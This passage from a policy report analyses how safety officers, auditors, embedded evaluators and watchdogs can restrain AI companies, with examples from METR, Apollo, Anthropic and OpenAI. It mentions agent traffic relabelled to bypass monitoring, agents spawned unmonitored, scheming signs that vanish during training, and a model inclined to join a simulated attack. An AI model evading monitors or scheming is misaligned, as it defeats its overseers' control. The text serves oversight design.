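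Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded the main objection: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic regarded this as a trade-off and was continuing to assess it.

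Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not justify withholding them from a parliamentary committee that would read them in confidence. The committee asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne also thought Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

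Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's stated reason applies only to publishing the material, and the company had already shown it to METR without, as far as anyone knows, helping a competitor. Anthropic might reasonably worry that a committee of politicians would be more likely to leak it than a few evaluators working under the company's own security rules. The committee might also struggle to interpret what it received, since METR's specialists found that difficult. One compromise would be to let the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, read the full report and advise the committee.

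### Did the findings change anything?

The smallest assessment led to the clearest change. Rein found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic fixed some of them. The fixes made the company's internal use of AI a little safer, but they didn't involve deciding whether to go ahead with a model.

At OpenAI, the investigators' requests led the company to gather more complete data, and OpenAI drew partly on their work when it wrote its own report. OpenAI paused work on Astra on 7 August, the day after the investigators' second visit ended, but the reason it gave was Astra's hacking ability, which they weren't there to assess. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test, though the investigators had no mandate to examine its plans for avoiding another incident.

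METR's influence on Anthropic's risk reports is harder to judge. In its May review of the February report, METR criticised it for relying on a staff survey with too few responses and loosely framed questions. By August, Anthropic was publicly acknowledging early signs of acceleration and growing uncertainty about the risks, which was the direction METR had been pushing. But the models had also improved a lot in six months, and Anthropic might have written the same thing without any outside review.

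None of METR's findings is known to have stopped or delayed a model. White told Byrne's committee that the findings were serious and that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps towards the principles in Amodei's latest essay, which include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. White didn't mention the early warning threshold or any decision Anthropic had made differently because of METR. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, nearly two months before METR published, so the assessment can't be what first persuaded him.

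Mowshowitz reports that many readers shortened their forecasts of when AI might take over AI research, and within a month a parliamentary committee was demanding the evidence. The embedded assessments at OpenAI should produce more findings.

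## Which design features give each arrangement force

Whether a safety officer, an auditor or an embedded evaluator can restrain an AI company depends on terms such as who can dismiss them, who pays them and what happens if nobody answers their report. A company can later weaken most of these terms without breaking a rule, so a good design has to anticipate how a company would get around it.

### Safety staff

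The most useful thing a company can give its safety staff is a default hold on launches that only a named safety officer can lift. If the officer has doubts, the launch waits, as a batch of medicine does when a Qualified Person won't certify it. OpenAI has described a weaker power for its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release until the company deals with the committee's concerns. Unless OpenAI's unpublished contract goes further, a launch will go ahead if the committee's directors are slow or badly briefed, because they have to step in to stop it.

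A company could get round a hold by changing the threshold that triggers it. OpenAI once said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework so that it might release even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar. A hold tied to the old limit would have lapsed when the limit did. One remedy is to apply new thresholds only to models whose training starts afterwards, so that nobody can change the rules to allow a particular launch.

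A company could also use the model internally without releasing it. OpenAI's framework for complying with California and EU law covers models deployed externally, but covers those deployed internally only "in some cases". A hold should apply to internal deployment too, at least whenever the company gives a model new permissions or lets many more staff use it.

If the chief executive can replace the officer, the hold may last only until their first serious disagreement. Only the board should be able to remove the officer, and it should record its reasons. But a chief executive who can't dismiss the officer can still cut the officer's computing budget or move the best testers to another team, so the board should have to approve those changes too. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Directors at such a company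 may owe their seats to the founder they are supposed to restrain.

A direct line to the board and a regulator would keep a warning from getting stuck below the people who can act on it, as one did at OpenAI in May 2026. A company could still make the line awkward to use by having the officer speak to the board only in emergencies, because every call would then look disloyal and managers would want to see the message first. Regular private meetings without executives would make the contact routine. The officer should bring the raw test results, because directors who read only management's summary can't tell what it leaves out.

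Pay is harder to get right. Dropping a launch bonus does little if the officer still holds millions of dollars in shares that would rise after a successful launch. Low pay would be a mistake, since the American banks with well-paid risk officers tended to take smaller risks. A high cash salary would help, and so would shares that the officer can't sell for several years, because a disaster after the launch would then cost the officer money too.

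Executives will sometimes overrule the officer, and sometimes they will be right. A written record of each decision to overrule, sent to the board and the regulator within days, makes a named person responsible for it, as Michael Griffin was at NASA in 2006. A company could avoid creating that record by talking the officer into withdrawing the objection. Thiokol's managers withdrew their objection before the Challenger launch, so a log of the times NASA overruled Thiokol would have been blank. The officer should write down a recommendation before discussing it with anyone who wants the launch, and the company should keep every later version. Internal auditors could check these records for gaps, since Gomez and colleagues include release gates and override controls in the auditors' remit.

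### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Someone other than the company should choose and pay its auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Donors can pay for some of this work. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

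A company could pay into a common fund and still control who evaluates it. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen the staff Transluce embeds there for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are good reasons to reject someone, but a company could probably use one of them as a pretext to keep out a persistent critic. The company should have to give the evaluator its reasons in writing, and the evaluator should be free to publish how many people the company rejected. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that decides when each review happens may commission one only when it expects good results.

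Evaluators may see less than they expected even after a company lets them in. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that Apollo had accused OpenAI of narrowing the four-month pilot less than three weeks after it was announced. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Apollo had announced four areas of work, including internal deployment. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

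The two sides may honestly disagree about what a vague agreement covers. Apollo Research had at least secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, and without that right the dispute might have stayed private. To prevent such disputes, the contract should list the models and systems the evaluators can examine. If a dispute still arises, someone outside the company should settle it within days. Transluce has to take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI first, and can then go to executives or the Safety and Security Committee.

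A company can also grant access to systems but not to the people who understand them. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. An evaluator who had only read the documentation would probably have missed this. Sydney Von Arx similarly told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing" when you interview them.

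Access can't be completely irrevocable, because a company must be able to lock an evaluator's account immediately if it is compromised. METR has disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. To keep a company from using security as an excuse to cut off an evaluator, the suspension should cover only the compromised account and end within a few days unless someone outside the company agrees to extend it.

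Editorial control lets evaluators choose their own conclusions, but a company can still remove the evidence behind them. Amodei's proposed limits on redaction, as summarised by Charnock and colleagues, would let a company remove commercially sensitive material, among other things. Such material could include most of what makes a frontier model work. A company could also make a harsh report read like a mild one through dozens of small cuts, each easy to defend.

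Evaluators should log every redaction and the reason for it. METR's Frontier Risk Report didn't do this for all the supporting context it left out. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is a better precedent because METR read the unredacted report and judged Anthropic's redactions against set criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the company's reasons (METR, 2026). When a company redacts the evaluator's own report, a second outside organisation could make the same check.

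Redaction also takes time. If a company has 30 days to review a report, findings about a model due out in two weeks will reach the public after the launch. Constantin reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, and that could cause the same delay. Either the launch should wait for the report, or the evaluators should be free to publish their main conclusion before the launch, without details that would help an attacker.

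A company can also accept a report and do nothing about it. Charnock and colleagues want the company to explain in its public response why it rejects any recommendation. Companies can act quickly when they want to. METR found a bug that left agents unmonitored when other agents had started them, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But a company can easily meet a deadline for responding by saying "we are reviewing this" or promising a fix next quarter, so it should have to accept or reject each serious finding before the launch. The evaluators should still have access when a fix is due, or they may not learn until their next visit whether the company made it.

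If the company rejects a serious finding, the evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for the worst cases. The company could negotiate a definition of those cases so narrow that none qualifies, or insist that both sides agree before anyone escalates. The evaluators alone should decide whether to escalate. Individual evaluators should also keep their whistleblowing rights, in case their organisation would rather protect its access than report a problem.

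### Watchdogs

Watchdogs have no contract with the company that could be improved, but a law can give them facts to check. It could require the company to publish exactly which version of the model it tested, the danger threshold, the result of every run and how many times executives overruled the safety staff. Without such facts, watchdogs mostly have to wait for a leak or for stray AI agents to turn up on a public website.

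A company could comply with a disclosure rule by publishing 200 pages of generalities, or by changing its tests so often that nobody can compare two models. It could also run a test five times and report the most reassuring score. A standard form, with penalties for false statements, would prevent much of this. Disclosure will help least with internal models, because watchdogs can't run the tests themselves to check the company's figures.

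### Two weeks before a launch

A company might have announced a launch date two weeks away when a test suggests that its model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. The first run scores slightly above the company's danger threshold and the second slightly below it, and the staff think they need a month to be sure. Everyone involved is being honest, and the model may well be safe.

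Safety staff who can only advise will probably lose the argument, because the chief executive will ask whether they are sure the model is dangerous, and they won't be. If the safety officer has a default hold, the model stays unreleased until the officer signs, so the chief executive has to ask what it would take to get a signature. The officer might accept something less than a month's delay, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers or blocking its answers on dangerous biology until the tests are finished. A chief executive who rejects both options can appeal to the board, which will already have both scores from the officer.

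An outside auditor might not hear about the test. Its last opinion probably covers an earlier model, and two weeks is less time than even a Level 1 audit normally takes. The auditor could have helped more a year earlier by insisting on a rule for conflicting results, such as always using the higher score. If its contract also requires the company to report any result near a threshold, the auditor can withdraw its opinion before the launch. Customers who buy only audited models would then have to wait, and the company's sales staff would press for a fix.

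Embedded evaluators would probably see both scores within a day or two and could find out why they differ. Perhaps the second run gave the model less time to work. The evaluators could tell the officer, who would then have good reason to trust the higher score. If the company must answer serious findings within five days, the evaluators could still take a bad answer to a government body a week before the launch.

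Under current law, that might not be enough, because neither California nor the European Commission could hold up the launch.

Watchdogs would probably learn nothing before the launch unless an employee talked. If the law required the company to publish every run, they could ask afterwards why it went ahead with one score above the threshold. By then it might be too late, especially if the company had published the model's weights. But staff who expect outsiders to read both scores have a reason to take the higher one seriously before the launch.

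The arrangements also strengthen each other. The embedded evaluators can explain the conflicting scores, and the officer's hold gives them time to finish before the launch. Their explanation supports the officer, who would otherwise be a single employee with only two ambiguous scores to cite. The auditor's rule makes the result harder to dismiss.

### An illustrative model

To stop a dangerous model, someone has to see the problem, report it and get the company to act. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives the chance of a stop, and comparing them can show where each arrangement is weakest. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

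| Arrangement | Seeing | Reporting | Acting | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Outside audit | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Embedded team | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Embedded team, with a legal duty on the company to act | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

The guesses for seeing and reporting reflect the trade-off between access and independence. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo on how signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from view before the final version, which is one reason to rate the embedded team above the auditors on seeing. But insiders miss things too. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a model called "Hacker-Opus", even though it showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

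If the three voluntary arrangements fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.80 × 0.89 × 0.83, or about 0.59. So the chance that at least one stops the model is about 0.41, roughly twice that of the internal staff alone.

That total is too high if one executive can overrule all three. Suppose the executive would act on a warning from anyone in 30 per cent of cases, only on a warning from the company's own staff in another 20 per cent, and would ignore every warning in the other half. Each arrangement alone would have the same chance of stopping the model as before. The chance that at least one of them sees and reports the problem is 0.83, and the chance that the internal staff do is 0.40. The chance that the three together would stop the model is therefore 0.3 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.40, or about 0.33. Adding more checkers could never raise the total above 0.5, because the executive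 would ignore all of them half the time.

Shared blind spots would matter less with these numbers. If the embedded team missed everything the internal staff missed, and the auditors missed everything the embedded team missed, the total would fall only from 0.41 to about 0.39, as long as their reports still went to different decision-makers.

If a legal duty raised the embedded team's last factor from 0.3 to 0.8, the team's chance of a stop would rise to 0.45, more than all three voluntary arrangements reach together. Making the auditors' reporting perfect would add only about one percentage point to their 0.11 chance. With the legal duty in place, and the other two arrangements unchanged and independent, the combined chance of a stop would be about 0.61.

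The company might respond to such a law by showing evaluators less. If that cut their chance of seeing the problem from 0.7 to 0.4, their chance of getting a stop would drop from 0.45 to about 0.26, so the law would also have to protect their access.

The three factors can also affect each other. Staff who expect executives to ignore them may stop reporting problems, so giving them more power to halt a release could make them more willing to speak up. The model counts only dangerous releases, so a company that never released anything would score 1.0. The figures don't measure how many safe AI models a design would delay, and a default hold would delay some.
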